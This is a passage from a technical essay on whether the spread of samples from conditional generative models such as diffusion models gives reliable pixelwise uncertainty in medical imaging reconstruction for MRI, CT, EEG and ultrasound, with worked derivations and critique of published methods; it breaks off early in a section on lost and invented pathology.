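# Sample Spread from Conditional Generative Models as an Uncertainty Estimate in Clinical Inverse Problems

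## Medical inverse problems and the case for reading sample spread as uncertainty

An inverse problem means recovering an unknown x from an indirect measurement y. In medical imaging, a device records radio signals, X-ray intensities or voltages on the scalp, and software reconstructs a picture of the body from the recording. Often the recording contains too little information to determine a single picture. A conditional generative model takes the recording and random noise and returns one possible picture, so repeated runs produce many pictures for the same patient. Several research groups now publish the variability among these pictures, called the sample spread, as a map of how uncertain each pixel is. Whether a clinician can rely on such a map depends on several assumptions.

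### Why many images fit one measurement

The measurement follows the equation

y = A(x) + noise

where x is the unknown image, written as a long list of pixel values, and A is the forward operator, the mathematical model of how the device turns x into y.

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. Researchers call the space of these coefficients k-space. Collecting all the coefficients takes a long time, so accelerated scans skip many. In their review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) build A from the sensitivities of the receiver coils, the Fourier transform and the undersampling pattern. They note that skipping coefficients often leaves A rank-deficient, meaning it has fewer independent equations than unknowns.

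Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and each detector reading depends on the total attenuation along one line. Sparse-view CT uses fewer angles to lower the radiation dose. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (Brinkmann, Schönlieb and Biguri, 2026) traces the noise to a known physical cause, photon counts. Few photons survive a path through dense tissue, so the readings along that path are the noisiest.

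Electroencephalography (EEG) source imaging is the most extreme of the three. Electrodes on the scalp record voltages, and the aim is to find which patches of cortex produced them. The forward operator, called the leadfield matrix, depends on the geometry of the head, the conductivity of its tissues and the positions of the electrodes (reviewed in *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*). In *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, Guo, Deng and Grover (2026) use a realistic head model with 60 electrodes and 4,699 cortical sources.

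Sixty equations cannot determine 4,699 unknowns, so at least 4,639 independent patterns of brain activity produce no voltage at any electrode in that model. These patterns belong to the null space of the linear operator A, which contains every v with Av = 0, so A(x + v) = Ax. The older review *EEG/MEG Source Imaging* explains that if two source patterns produce the same recording, their difference is a "silent" source that produces none, and that adding a silent source to any solution gives another solution that fits just as well.

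In *Using data-driven Markov chains for MRI reconstruction with Joint Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2022 conference abstract, Luo, Heide and Uecker simulated a single-coil MRI scanner that kept only every second line of k-space. The image then folds over on itself, so the data determine only the sum of the brightnesses at two points half an image apart. If that sum is 10, the pairs (7, 3), (5, 5) and (9, 1) all fit the data perfectly. Extra coils with different sensitivities would help to separate the two points.

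Noise also obscures changes to the image that alter the measurement by less than the noise does. Brinkmann and colleagues measure this with ‖Σ^(−1/2)Av‖, where Σ is the noise covariance and v is a change to the image of unit size. If this is zero, v is in the null space. If it is small but positive, v is in what they call the effective null space, where the change is visible in principle but hard to estimate.

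### Prior, likelihood and posterior

If the measurement alone cannot choose among the candidates, something else must. In the Bayesian treatment, the prior p(x) is the distribution of images before any measurement. The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of the recording if the image were x, and the forward operator and the noise model determine it completely. The posterior p(x | y) is the distribution of images given the recording, and Bayes' rule combines the other two:

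p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x)

With Gaussian noise, the likelihood falls exponentially with the squared mismatch between Ax and the recording y, so it is constant along the null space of A.

Guo and colleagues work out what this implies for the unmeasured part of the image. They split x into a component α that affects the measurement and a component β in the null space. For a known linear operator, and noise that does not depend on the image, the posterior factorises as

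p(x | y) = p(α | y) p(β | α)

The recording y appears only in the first factor. Once α is fixed, y gives no further information about β, and anything the model adds about β comes from the association between visible and invisible parts in the prior. The variability that remains in β when α is known exactly is the intrinsic ambiguity of the problem. For example, *Exact Spectral Uncertainty Decomposition for Linear-Gaussian Bayesian M/EEG Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior covariance of the brain sources divides exactly into a part that the data inform and a null part that keeps its prior value.

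In the folded MRI scan, a model assigns (7, 3) a higher probability than (5, 5) only because heads in its training set tended to look that way. A posterior is always specific to a population of patients, so the same recording has a different posterior if the population changes.

### How generative models draw samples

Nobody can write down the prior for images of human heads as a formula, so researchers learn it, or learn the posterior directly, from examples. Most use one of four families of model, which differ in how they turn random noise into an image. *Conditional Invertible Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (Denker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares the older three.

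A conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which maps the measurement and a random vector z to an image, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Drawing a new sample takes one new z and one pass through the generator, but a GAN can't compute how probable a given image is. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into a short code and to reconstruct them from it. To sample, one draws a random code and decodes it; in the conditional version, the decoder also takes the measurement as input. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data. Denker and colleagues point out that the noise model inside a VAE often makes its images blurry.

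A normalizing flow passes the random vector through a chain of transformations. Because each one is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact probability density of any image under the model, and training can directly maximise the density of the examples. The invertibility requirement restricts the layers the network can use.

Diffusion models now produce most of the spread maps in this literature. During training, a network learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths added to clean images. Nagler, Zach and Pock (2026), in *Product-of-Gaussian-mixture diffusion models for joint nonlinear MRI reconstruction*, explain why learning to denoise is enough to generate images. Tweedie's formula links the best denoised estimate to the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which points towards more probable images. To generate an image, the algorithm starts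 from pure noise and moves in small steps along the score while the noise level falls. Most versions also add fresh noise at each step. Different random seeds therefore produce different images.

How the measurement enters is a separate choice. One option is to train on pairs (x, y), so that the network takes y as an input and learns the posterior directly. The physics of the device is then implicit in the pairs. The alternative is a plug-and-play sampler, which combines a generative model trained on images alone with the forward operator at the time of use. Taking logarithms and gradients in Bayes' rule shows how:

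∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The network supplies the first term on the right, and the scanner's equation supplies the second. Because the network is trained without reference to any particular scanner, the same one can be used with many. Nagler and colleagues observe that methods trained on paired data typically get worse when the acquisition changes, for example when the scanner follows a different path through k-space. However, the likelihood term is intractable for the partly noisy images in the middle of the diffusion process, so samplers usually approximate it.

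Barba, Kirschner and Béjar (2026) combine the two approaches in *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction*. They give their network a crude reconstruction of the patient as input, then correct its output against the measured projections. They found that without this correction, the reconstructions almost never agreed with the data.

### From K draws to a spread map

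The computation of a spread map is the same for all of these models. Hold the measurement y and the weights of the network fixed. Run the model K times with fresh random noise, which gives the images x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾. At each pixel i, average the K values:

mᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

Then take the root of the average squared deviation from that mean:

sᵢ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − mᵢ)²]

The values mᵢ form the mean image, which usually serves as the reconstruction because the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error. The values sᵢ form the standard-deviation map. Some groups show the variance, sᵢ², and some divide by K − 1 instead of K. As *Null-Space Diffusion Restoration with Adaptive Uncertainty-Guided Fusion for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction* (2026) points out, the standard deviation has the practical advantage of being in the same units as the image.

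Suppose five draws for the two overlapping points in the folded scan are (6, 4), (8, 2), (7, 3), (5, 5) and (9, 1). The mean is (7, 3), and the standard deviation is about 1.4 at each point, so the map marks both as uncertain. Yet their sum is 10 in every draw. A pixel-by-pixel map doesn't show how pixels vary together, so a clinician who needs the total over a region can't get its uncertainty from the map, but can calculate it from the draws.

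The number of draws also limits the precision of the map. If the values at a pixel are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from K draws is about 1/√(2(K − 1)), or 24% for ten draws and 7% for a hundred. Published maps use both sample sizes, and a map from ten draws will look grainy even if the model is perfect.

### The case for trusting the map

People publish these maps because a single reconstruction can look sharp and realistic in places where the data barely constrain it. Draws from the posterior show the range of images that remain plausible, so the reader may trust the picture where the draws agree but should be careful where they differ.

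Luo, Blumenthal and colleagues made an early version of this case for diffusion models in MRI with *Bayesian MRI Reconstruction with Joint Uncertainty Estimation using Diffusion Models* (2022). They trained a diffusion model on an image database, combined it with the scanner equation, and drew samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores a distribution through a long series of small random moves. They computed a mean image and an uncertainty map from the samples, and tested the method on scans with 10-fold undersampling. The journal version, *Bayesian MRI reconstruction with joint uncertainty estimation* (2023), lists among its conclusions "the benefits of also quantifying the uncertainty for every pixel".

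The project page for *Bayesian MRI reconstruction with joint uncertainty estimation using diffusion models* distinguishes uncertainty about the network's weights from uncertainty due to missing k-space data, with the Bayesian method covering only the latter. The page also has the most persuasive illustration of sample spread as an uncertainty estimate. At 8-fold acceleration, the reconstructions contained hallucinations, structures that looked anatomical but were absent from the fully sampled scan, and thresholded confidence intervals computed from the draws highlighted them. A radiologist would want this kind of warning, but the example was selected and does not show how often a hallucination appears in all the draws and so escapes the threshold.

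A result in the group's conference abstract weakens the case for reading spread as uncertainty. Luo and colleagues reconstructed one undersampled scan with two networks, the second of which used more noise levels. The second network's samples varied less, and the group took this to mean "we are more confident" in its reconstruction. That network was also more accurate, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of pixel accuracy) of 37.24 dB against 36.06 dB. But for a given population, one scan has only one posterior, so at most one of the two spreads could have been right. Part of the difference in spread therefore came from the networks rather than the missing data.

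Members of the same group still make this case. Blumenthal, Holliber and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for MR Image Reconstruction*, list among the advantages of the Bayesian approach uncertainty maps that can show when too little data has made a reconstruction unreliable. The review *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction* also treats repeated draws as a way to quantify uncertainty at each voxel, on the grounds that a diffusion model conditioned on the data implicitly represents the full posterior.

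The strongest recent claim comes from *DiffSOS* (March 2026), which reconstructs maps of the speed of sound in tissue from the waveforms recorded by a ring of ultrasound transducers. Such maps can help to detect solid tumours. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained a conditional diffusion model on pairs of waveforms and true maps, using 1,140 simulated cases built from anatomically realistic prostate models and keeping a tenth for testing. For each test waveform, they ran the model ten times with the same weights but different random noise, and computed the variance at every pixel. Each run takes 0.29 seconds, so ten take only about three seconds. The variance was high in the same regions as the difference between the true map and the mean of the ten samples, and they concluded that the variance maps "act as a reliable proxy for failure".

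This is evidence that the draws disagree where the model tends to err. It supports ranking regions by trustworthiness within one kind of data. It does not establish the scale of the variances, because the correlation with the error would be unchanged if every variance in the map were a hundred times too small. The test cases also came from the same simulator as the training cases, so the experiment could not show how the map behaves when the anatomy or the transducers differ. And since all ten passes share the same weights, a mistake that the network makes in every pass produces no spread. Wu and colleagues accurately describe their variance as sensitivity to sampling noise, which is a narrower claim than "failure".

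Other groups publish similar maps but claim much less for them. Brinkmann and colleagues drew 20 reconstructions for each of five CT settings and showed their standard deviation beside the actual error. In the noise-free scan with 40 views, both were concentrated at anatomical boundaries. With X-ray noise, both spread through the lung and soft tissue, and when a large range of angles was missing, both showed a directional pattern. Despite these similarities, they call the maps "empirical variability diagnostics rather than calibrated posterior-uncertainty estimates". If the estimates were calibrated, intervals built from the spread would contain the true value as often as their stated probability.

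Brinkmann and colleagues' own comparison shows why caution is warranted. On the noise-free scan, the average standard deviation was 0.0079 for their sampler and between 0.0117 and 0.0245 for four established ones. They acknowledge that a low value may simply mean a sampler explored too little.

In the preprint *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026), Nagler and colleagues compute variance maps from 100 reconstructions. They acknowledge that heuristics in the algorithm and the intractable likelihood keep their samples from following the true posterior, but they still consider the maps useful for seeing where uncertainty lies. As they expected, the variance grew when they raised the acceleration factor from three to five. A sound map must show this increase, but many maps with the wrong scale would show it too.

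So the disagreement is mainly about what kind of statement a spread map makes. As a guide to where to look twice, it has decent support in all of these papers. As a number that tells a clinician how wrong the image may be, it needs a longer argument, which its advocates seldom write out in full. The argument has five premises:

1. Draws from the true posterior have a spread that matches the expected error of the reconstruction. This is a mathematical claim, and it concerns an ideal model.

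2. The training population represents this patient. When Luo and colleagues shifted the head within their folded scan, the errors grew, partly because the training images contained no shifted heads.

3. Training recovered the conditional distribution of images given measurements, including its width. A model can produce excellent mean images and still get the width wrong. *DiffSOS* leans heavily on this premise, because its network learned the whole posterior from about 900 simulated pairs. A plug-and-play sampler needs the corresponding assumption about its prior.

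4. The sampler draws from that distribution, using correct physics. Nagler and colleagues explicitly concede that theirs does so only approximately. For a model trained on pairs, the physics has to be right in the data that produced the pairs.

5. The displayed spread concerns the quantity the clinician needs. A standard deviation per pixel may answer a question about the brightness of one point. The volume of a tumour, or whether a lesion exists at all, depends on many pixels together, and its uncertainty has to come from measuring that quantity in each draw.

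## What sample spread measures when the model is correct

The case for spread maps starts with the premise of an ideal model, one that samples from the true posterior for the patient's population. A short proof shows that the spread of this model's samples matches the expected error of the reconstruction. That expected error is an average over many patients, so it need not equal the error for the clinician's one patient.

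### The spread-error identity

Patients whose scans produce the same recording y can have different true images, because y does not determine x. Across the population, those images follow the posterior p(x | y) by definition. The ideal model draws its K images from the same posterior, using random noise that is independent of the patient. Given y, the true image and the K draws are therefore K + 1 independent samples from one distribution, and a person shown them in random order could pick out the true image no better than chance.

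Such a set is exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two members leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Weather forecasters rely on the same property when they run an ensemble, a group of forecasts for the same day. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, treat an ensemble as reliable if its members are exchangeable with the weather that actually occurs.

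Now take one pixel. Let x be its true value, μ = E[x | y] its posterior mean and v = Var(x | y) its posterior variance. If the reconstruction is μ, its expected squared error is

E[(x − μ)² | y] = v

which is simply the definition of variance. The draws have variance v too, so with enough of them the squared spread converges to the expected squared error.

With only K draws, the reconstruction is their average m instead of μ. Its error has two parts:

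x − m = (x − μ) − (m − μ)

Given y, the two parts are independent and each averages zero, so the cross term vanishes when we square and take the expectation. The first part contributes v, and the second contributes v/K, the variance of an average of K independent draws. Hence

E[(x − m)² | y] = (1 + 1/K) v

*A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, 2022) proves that, for whole images, a single draw has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, and the average of ten draws has 10% more. If the standard-deviation map divides by the number of draws, K, its square averages (K − 1)/K times the posterior variance, v. With ten draws, the map's square averages 0.9v while the squared error averages 1.1v, so even a perfect model has a typical error about 11% larger than its map. Dividing by K − 1 instead removes about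 half of this gap.

Researchers can also test the identity without knowing v, because it implies that averaging P draws should reduce the squared error of a single draw by a factor of 2P/(P + 1), or 2.9 dB for 32 draws. On brain MRI with 4-fold acceleration, Bendel and colleagues' conditional GAN gained 2.6 dB, from 36.96 to 39.55 dB. An older GAN gained only 0.03 dB because its draws were almost identical. The close match for Bendel and colleagues' model is partly by design, since they adjusted its training until the error ratio for eight draws was correct on validation data.

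The same algebra shows what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose its draws have mean μ′ and variance s² at this pixel. Then

E[(x − m)² | y] = v + (μ′ − μ)² + s²/K

The spread s² affects the error only through the last term, which goes to zero as K grows. The remaining terms are the true posterior variance and the squared bias of the model, neither of which depends on s². Even a thousand draws from a wrong model would therefore give a precise estimate of s² but not of the error.

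A model's spread can also equal its average error when its posterior is wrong. Consider a model that ignores the recording and draws from the prior. For a pixel with prior variance 1, its squared spread is 1, and the squared error of its mean, averaged over all patients, is also 1. The model is useless even though it satisfies the identity. Dirkson and Buehner demonstrate a subtler case in weather ensembles, where forecasts with the wrong overall variance still satisfy it because a second error, in how the forecasts vary with each other and with the truth, cancels the first.

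### One patient's error

The identity puts no limit on the error in any one patient. Suppose the posterior at a pixel is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 units. Among patients with the same recording, and therefore the same spread map, the posterior mean is wrong by more than 10 units in about 32%, by more than 20 units in about 5%, and by less than 3 units in about 24%.

Spread is a worse guide to the error in an individual patient when the posterior includes a rare alternative. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients with a given recording has a small lesion that raises a pixel from 0 to 100. The posterior mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10. The reconstruction is wrong by 1 for the 99 patients without the lesion and by 99, about ten times the spread, for the patient with it. The mean squared error still equals the posterior variance exactly, since (99 × 1² + 99²)/100 = 99.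 Ten draws would contain no lesion about 90% of the time, and the spread computed from them would then be zero at that pixel.

In meteorology, Whitaker and Loughe's *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (1998) argues that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation* explains that this is because spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a forecast of the error based on spread should itself be a probability distribution.

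A short calculation shows how low the correlation can be. Let the error at each pixel be the spread s times a standard Gaussian variable, which is the ideal case, and let c be the standard deviation of s across pixels divided by its mean. The correlation between the spread and the absolute error is then about

0.80c / √(0.36 + c²)

This gives a correlation of 0.31 for c = 0.25 and 0.51 for c = 0.5, and the correlation never exceeds 0.80. If every pixel has the same spread, the correlation is zero, even though the spread is exactly right. Whitaker and Loughe likewise expected a stronger correlation where the spread varies more from day to day, and thought spread was most useful as a predictor when it is unusually large or small. A weak correlation between a spread map and an error map is therefore poor evidence against a model.

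Each patient has only one true image, so a single case cannot show whether the posterior was right. Dirkson and Buehner make the same point about forecasts, which have one outcome each. Any test has to pool patients, so it no longer conditions on a single y.

### The posterior, the learned distribution, the sampler and doubt about the model

The true posterior p(x | y) does not depend on any trained network, and outside simulations it is unknown. The draws in a published map come from the distribution the software produces, not from the true posterior, and papers often do not clearly distinguish the two.

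The learned conditional distribution, p_φ(x | y), is the one that a network with weights φ represents after training. For a plug-and-play sampler, it is the learned prior combined with the likelihood by Bayes' rule. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the variance of such a distribution is the smallest expected squared error if the distribution is correct. They stress that nothing guarantees that it matches reality.

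The sampler's output distribution, q(x | y), describes the images that the program produces. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of diffusion samplers, distinguishes it from the learned posterior because an approximate algorithm can sample that posterior inaccurately even when the network is perfect.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the learned distribution is correct. A Bayesian would express much of it as p(φ | D), a distribution over the model's weights φ given the training data D.

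Suppose the true posterior at a pixel has a standard deviation of 4, the network learned a distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and the sampler's shortcuts reduce it to 2. A thousand draws will then estimate the 2 to within a few percent, but more draws won't bring the estimate closer to 4. The variance of the draws converges to the variance of q, the distribution the sampler actually draws from. Reaching the true value requires assuming that q matches the learned distribution and that the learned distribution matches the posterior. *DIFR3CT* (2024), which reconstructs three-dimensional CT volumes from a few flat X-rays, overlooks this when it treats the variance of draws from its learned distribution as converging to "the true *aleatoric* uncertainty" as their number grows.

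Redrawing the noise cannot reveal model uncertainty either. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, use the law of total variance to divide the variance of a prediction into a part within each set of weights and a part between them:

Var(x | y, D) = E_φ[Var(x | y, φ)] + Var_φ(E[x | y, φ])

A spread map with fixed weights estimates Var(x | y, φ) for one value of φ. It omits the second term because variance between sets of weights can't be measured from a single set. For example, suppose two networks fit the training data equally well. For one pixel, both produce draws with variance 1, but the mean is 10 for the first network and 14 for the second. If both are equally credible, the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5. A hospital that has only the first network will see a variance of 1 however often it runs the model. If the true value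 is 14, it lies four standard deviations from the first network's mean.

Estimating the missing term requires varying the model's weights, for example by training an ensemble of networks. Chan and colleagues trained an extra network that generates many sets of weights for a diffusion model, and drew several images with each set.

Even with fixed weights, a badly trained network may produce draws that vary too much or too little. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, point out that the random steps of a diffusion model produce variation even when the model is well trained. Output variance alone therefore does not show whether there is epistemic uncertainty.

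### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Many papers divide uncertainty into aleatoric (from chance) and epistemic (from lack of knowledge). These terms have no settled meaning in inverse problems, and authors disagree most about which one covers the uncertainty from missing measurements.

Wu and colleagues call the spread in their ultrasound maps aleatoric, which they define as variability from the sampling process. Chan and colleagues also count ill-posedness as aleatoric, but say that the variance of the measurement noise measures it. This can't be right for a scan that skips part of k-space, because many images would fit the recording even if the noise were zero. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) instead groups diverse samples from a diffusion model with an ensemble of separately trained networks, and describes both as capturing epistemic uncertainty. Qiu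 and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty mainly to measurement noise, and list the information lost by the forward operator as epistemic, along with errors in the prior.

The disagreement arises partly because a common definition calls uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, without specifying what kind of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which the answer depends on the kind of data. A hidden fair coin determines the label in region 1, while labels in region 0 are random and unrelated to the coin. If all the training data come from region 0, no amount of them helps to predict the label in region 1, but a single observation from region 1 reveals it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the data one can collect.

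A scanner's null space behaves similarly if we treat the patient's image as the hidden quantity. A million more training images may improve the estimate of how the visible and invisible parts of an image are related, but they won't reduce the real variation in the invisible part. Repeating the scan with the same lines of k-space missing won't reduce it either, but collecting the missing lines would. The ambiguity is therefore irreducible under one scanning protocol and reducible under another, so both labels have some justification.

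The terms "intrinsic ambiguity" and "model uncertainty" are clearer than "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because they name the source of the doubt. The latter two appear below only where other authors use them.

### Dividing the variance of the null space

Even a correct posterior mixes two sources of variation in the unmeasured part of the image. Guo and colleagues separate them using the visible component α and the null-space component β. The law of total variance gives

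Var(β | y) = E[Var(β | α, y) | y] + Var(E[β | α, y] | y)

Since y adds nothing about β once α is known, we can drop it from the inner terms:

Var(β | y) = E[Var(β | α) | y] + Var(E[β | α] | y)

The first term is the intrinsic ambiguity, averaged over the values of α that remain plausible. The second is propagated measurement noise. Noise leaves α uncertain, and since the best guess for β depends on α, that guess becomes uncertain too. Without noise, y determines α, the second term vanishes, and only the ambiguity at the true α remains.

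A problem with two unknowns, a and b, illustrates both terms. The unknowns are Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the population is 0.8. The device records y = a + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. It does not respond to b.

If we knew a exactly, our best guess for b would be 0.8a, and the variance around that guess would be

Var(b | a) = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

This is the intrinsic ambiguity. In fact we know only y. Adding the precision of the prior, 1, to that of the measurement, 1/0.25 = 4, gives a precision of 5, so

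Var(a | y) = 1/5 = 0.2

The guess 0.8a inherits this uncertainty, multiplied by 0.8²:

Var(0.8a | y) = 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128

Together these give

Var(b | y) = 0.36 + 0.128 = 0.488

The standard formula for a Gaussian pair gives the same posterior variance directly, 1 − 0.8²/1.25 = 0.488. The spread of ideal draws of b is the square root of this variance, about 0.70. For patients with y = 1, the posterior mean of b is 0.64, and 95% have a true b between about −0.73 and 2.01.

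Repeating the measurement reduces only the propagated part. Averaging four measurements cuts the noise variance to 0.0625 and the propagated part to about 0.038, which lowers the total to 0.398. More repeats cannot bring the total below the ambiguity of 0.36, and reducing that requires a measurement that responds to b. If a and b were uncorrelated, measuring a would give no information about b, so the ambiguity would be 1 and measurement noise would make no difference.

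Both terms assume a known correlation of 0.8. A network has to learn the correlation from examples, and neither 0.36 nor 0.128 includes the uncertainty about the learned value, which is called model uncertainty.

A pixel in a real image usually contains both visible and invisible patterns. If its brightness is a + b, the ambiguity is still 0.36, but the best guess given a is now 1.8a, so noise contributes 1.8² × 0.2 = 0.648. The total is 1.008, and most of it now comes from noise. How much of a spread map is ambiguity and how much is noise therefore depends on whether the map shows only the null-space component or the complete image.

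### The knee MRI experiment

Guo and colleagues applied the division to single-coil knee scans from the public fastMRI dataset, with a mask that keeps 25% of the Fourier coefficients. To compute the visible component, they take the Fourier transform of a fully sampled image, set the skipped coefficients to zero and transform back. Subtracting the result from the original image leaves the null-space component.

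They trained a diffusion model on clean pairs to generate the null-space component from the visible one. To map the ambiguity, they gave the model the true visible component of a held-out slice, drew many null-space components, and computed the variance at each pixel. To map the total uncertainty, they added noise to the visible component and repeated the calculation over many realisations of that noise. They then varied the noise level and averaged the variances over all pixels of 50 held-out slices.

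The ambiguity stayed approximately flat as the noise increased, while the total rose. The ambiguity is flat by design because its calculation always uses the noise-free visible component. This confirms that the simulation works but is not a finding about knees. The rising total is more informative because it shows that the model's estimates of the missing structure depend on the visible component. A monolithic sampler, which generates the complete image at once, would give only the total.

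Guo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the propagated variance. If a change of size δ in the visible component never moves the model's average guess by more than Lδ, the propagated variance is at most L² times the expected squared size of the noise. Halving the noise's standard deviation therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. In the two-variable example, L is 0.8, which gives the factor of 0.64.

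Their calculation of the total differs slightly from the formula it illustrates. They add noise to the true visible component, whereas the formula averages over the posterior of that component given one noisy recording. The posterior is narrower than the added noise because the prior also supplies information. In the two-variable example, their procedure would give a variance of 0.25 for a instead of 0.2, and a propagated part of 0.16 instead of 0.128. The difference is negligible when the noise is small. At higher noise levels, some of the rise may also be the network's response to unfamiliar inputs, because it was trained only on clean visible components.

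The larger limitation is that both maps show the model's own predictions. The fastMRI data contain one true image per scan, so Guo and colleagues could not compare those predictions with the true ambiguity, and a network that learned the wrong null-space distribution would also have produced a flat line and a rising one. They could make the comparison in a Gaussian simulation with 32 visible and 64 invisible dimensions. After training on 100,000 examples, the ratio of their diffusion model's variances to the exact values averaged 0.985 in the invisible dimensions. A network can therefore learn intrinsic ambiguity accurately when the distribution is simple and examples are plentiful. However, in the same paper's simulated EEG problem, neither of the two networks they examined closely learned the correct null-space distribution.

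## How the training population determines the spread

A network can learn the distribution of its training images perfectly and still give the wrong uncertainty for a patient from a different population. The case for spread maps therefore also depends on the training population representing the patient. This matters most in the null space, where the scan cannot correct a wrong prior.

### Where the null-space spread comes from

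Guo and colleagues showed that once the visible part α of an image is fixed, the recording adds no information about the invisible part β, so a model must take p(β | α) from its prior. A network learns this distribution from training images, each of which supplies one pair (α, β). For a new patient, the model generates values of β like those that accompanied similar values of α in training, and these samples vary about as much as the β values in those training cases.

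Suppose the two overlapping brightnesses in the folded MRI scan add up to 10, and every head in the training set with that sum had a split close to (7, 3). Every draw will then be close to (7, 3), and the map will show both points as certain, although (2, 8) fits the recording equally well. A training cohort of more similar people produces a narrower spread, even with the same scanner and the same missing lines of k-space.

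The two-variable example gives the size of the effect. The device now records a without noise and still doesn't respond to b, and both unknowns have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose their correlation in the training population is 0.99. A model that has learned this perfectly will guess 0.99a for b, and its draws will have a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14

In the clinic's population, the correlation is 0.8 and b = 0.8a + e, where e is independent of a and has variance 0.36. The error of the model's guess is therefore −0.19a + e. Its root-mean-square is √(0.19² + 0.36) = 0.63, about 4.5 times the reported spread. The nominal 95% interval, 0.99a ± 0.28, contains the true b for only about 34% of the clinic's patients overall (the marginal coverage) and about 29% of those with a = 2. Most of the error comes from e, which is real variation among the clinic's patients that the training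 cohort lacked.

The clinic could not detect this error from its recordings alone. They look like the training recordings, because a has the same distribution in both populations, and every draw exactly reproduces the recording it was conditioned on. To detect the error, the clinic would need patients whose b is known from another source.

The spread can also be too wide. A model trained where the correlation is 0.8 and used where it is 0.99 gives a standard deviation of 0.60, but its root-mean-square error is 0.24. Adding variety to a training set therefore widens the spread but does not by itself make it correct.

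*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proves a related result without using probabilities. Let D be the largest distance between any two realistic images that fit a recording to within the noise. If a model's outputs for that recording are realistic, fit the data, and all lie within some distance η < D/2 of each other, then there is a realistic image, consistent with the same recording, on which the model hallucinates a detail. This is because, by the triangle inequality, any output is at least D/2 away from one of the two most different images, and that image could be the true one.

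The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how many patients have the image that the model neglects. If almost none do, a narrow spread is correct. The correct spread depends on the clinic's population, and the scanner's equation does not determine it.

### Lesions that are rare or absent in training

Suppose a recording is 20 times more probable if the patient has a certain small lesion than if they don't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds of a lesion by 20. If 1 in 1,000 training patients had one, the odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a posterior probability of 2%. A set of 20 draws will then contain no lesion about two times in three. If 10% of the clinic's patients have such a lesion, the correct posterior for the same recording is 69%.

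The table extends the calculation to other training populations. The last column gives a pixel's standard deviation over a very large number of draws, assuming that the lesion raises that pixel from 0 to 100.

| Training patients with the lesion | Posterior probability | Chance that 20 draws all omit it | Standard deviation at the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 67% | 14 |
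| 1 in 100 | 17% | 3% | 37 |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | almost 0% | 46 |

At the clinic where 10% of patients have the lesion, the model trained at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 gives a standard deviation of 14 at this pixel, but its root-mean-square error among patients with this recording is about 81. More draws would help a reader notice the lesion, since about 150 draws give a 95% chance that at least one contains it, but the expected share of draws containing it would still be 2%.

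If no training patient had the lesion, the prior odds are zero and remain zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so all the draws can agree and be wrong. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, expect uncertainty from cases missing in the training data to be underestimated and to contribute to hallucinations.

Real networks rarely assign any image a probability of exactly zero, and many samplers pull each draw towards the recording. A lesion unlike anything in training can therefore still appear in the samples if the scanner measured it well. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much of a departure from the normal average the posterior mean keeps in one Gaussian component of the image. The fraction kept is r/(1 + r), where r is the component's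 variance among normal images divided by the variance of the measurement noise.

For a, the earlier prior variance of 1 and noise variance of 0.25 give an r of 4 and a fraction of 80%. A lesion that raises a from 0 to 5 therefore appears as 4 on average. This average shortfall of 1 is more than twice the reported spread, a posterior standard deviation of 0.45. In the null space, r is zero, so a trace of the lesion can survive only through an association with something visible.

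### Experiments on lost and invented pathology

*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes hallucination as either the loss of tissue features or their leakage into the image. It warns that networks trained on population data may add features common among the training subjects but absent in the patient.

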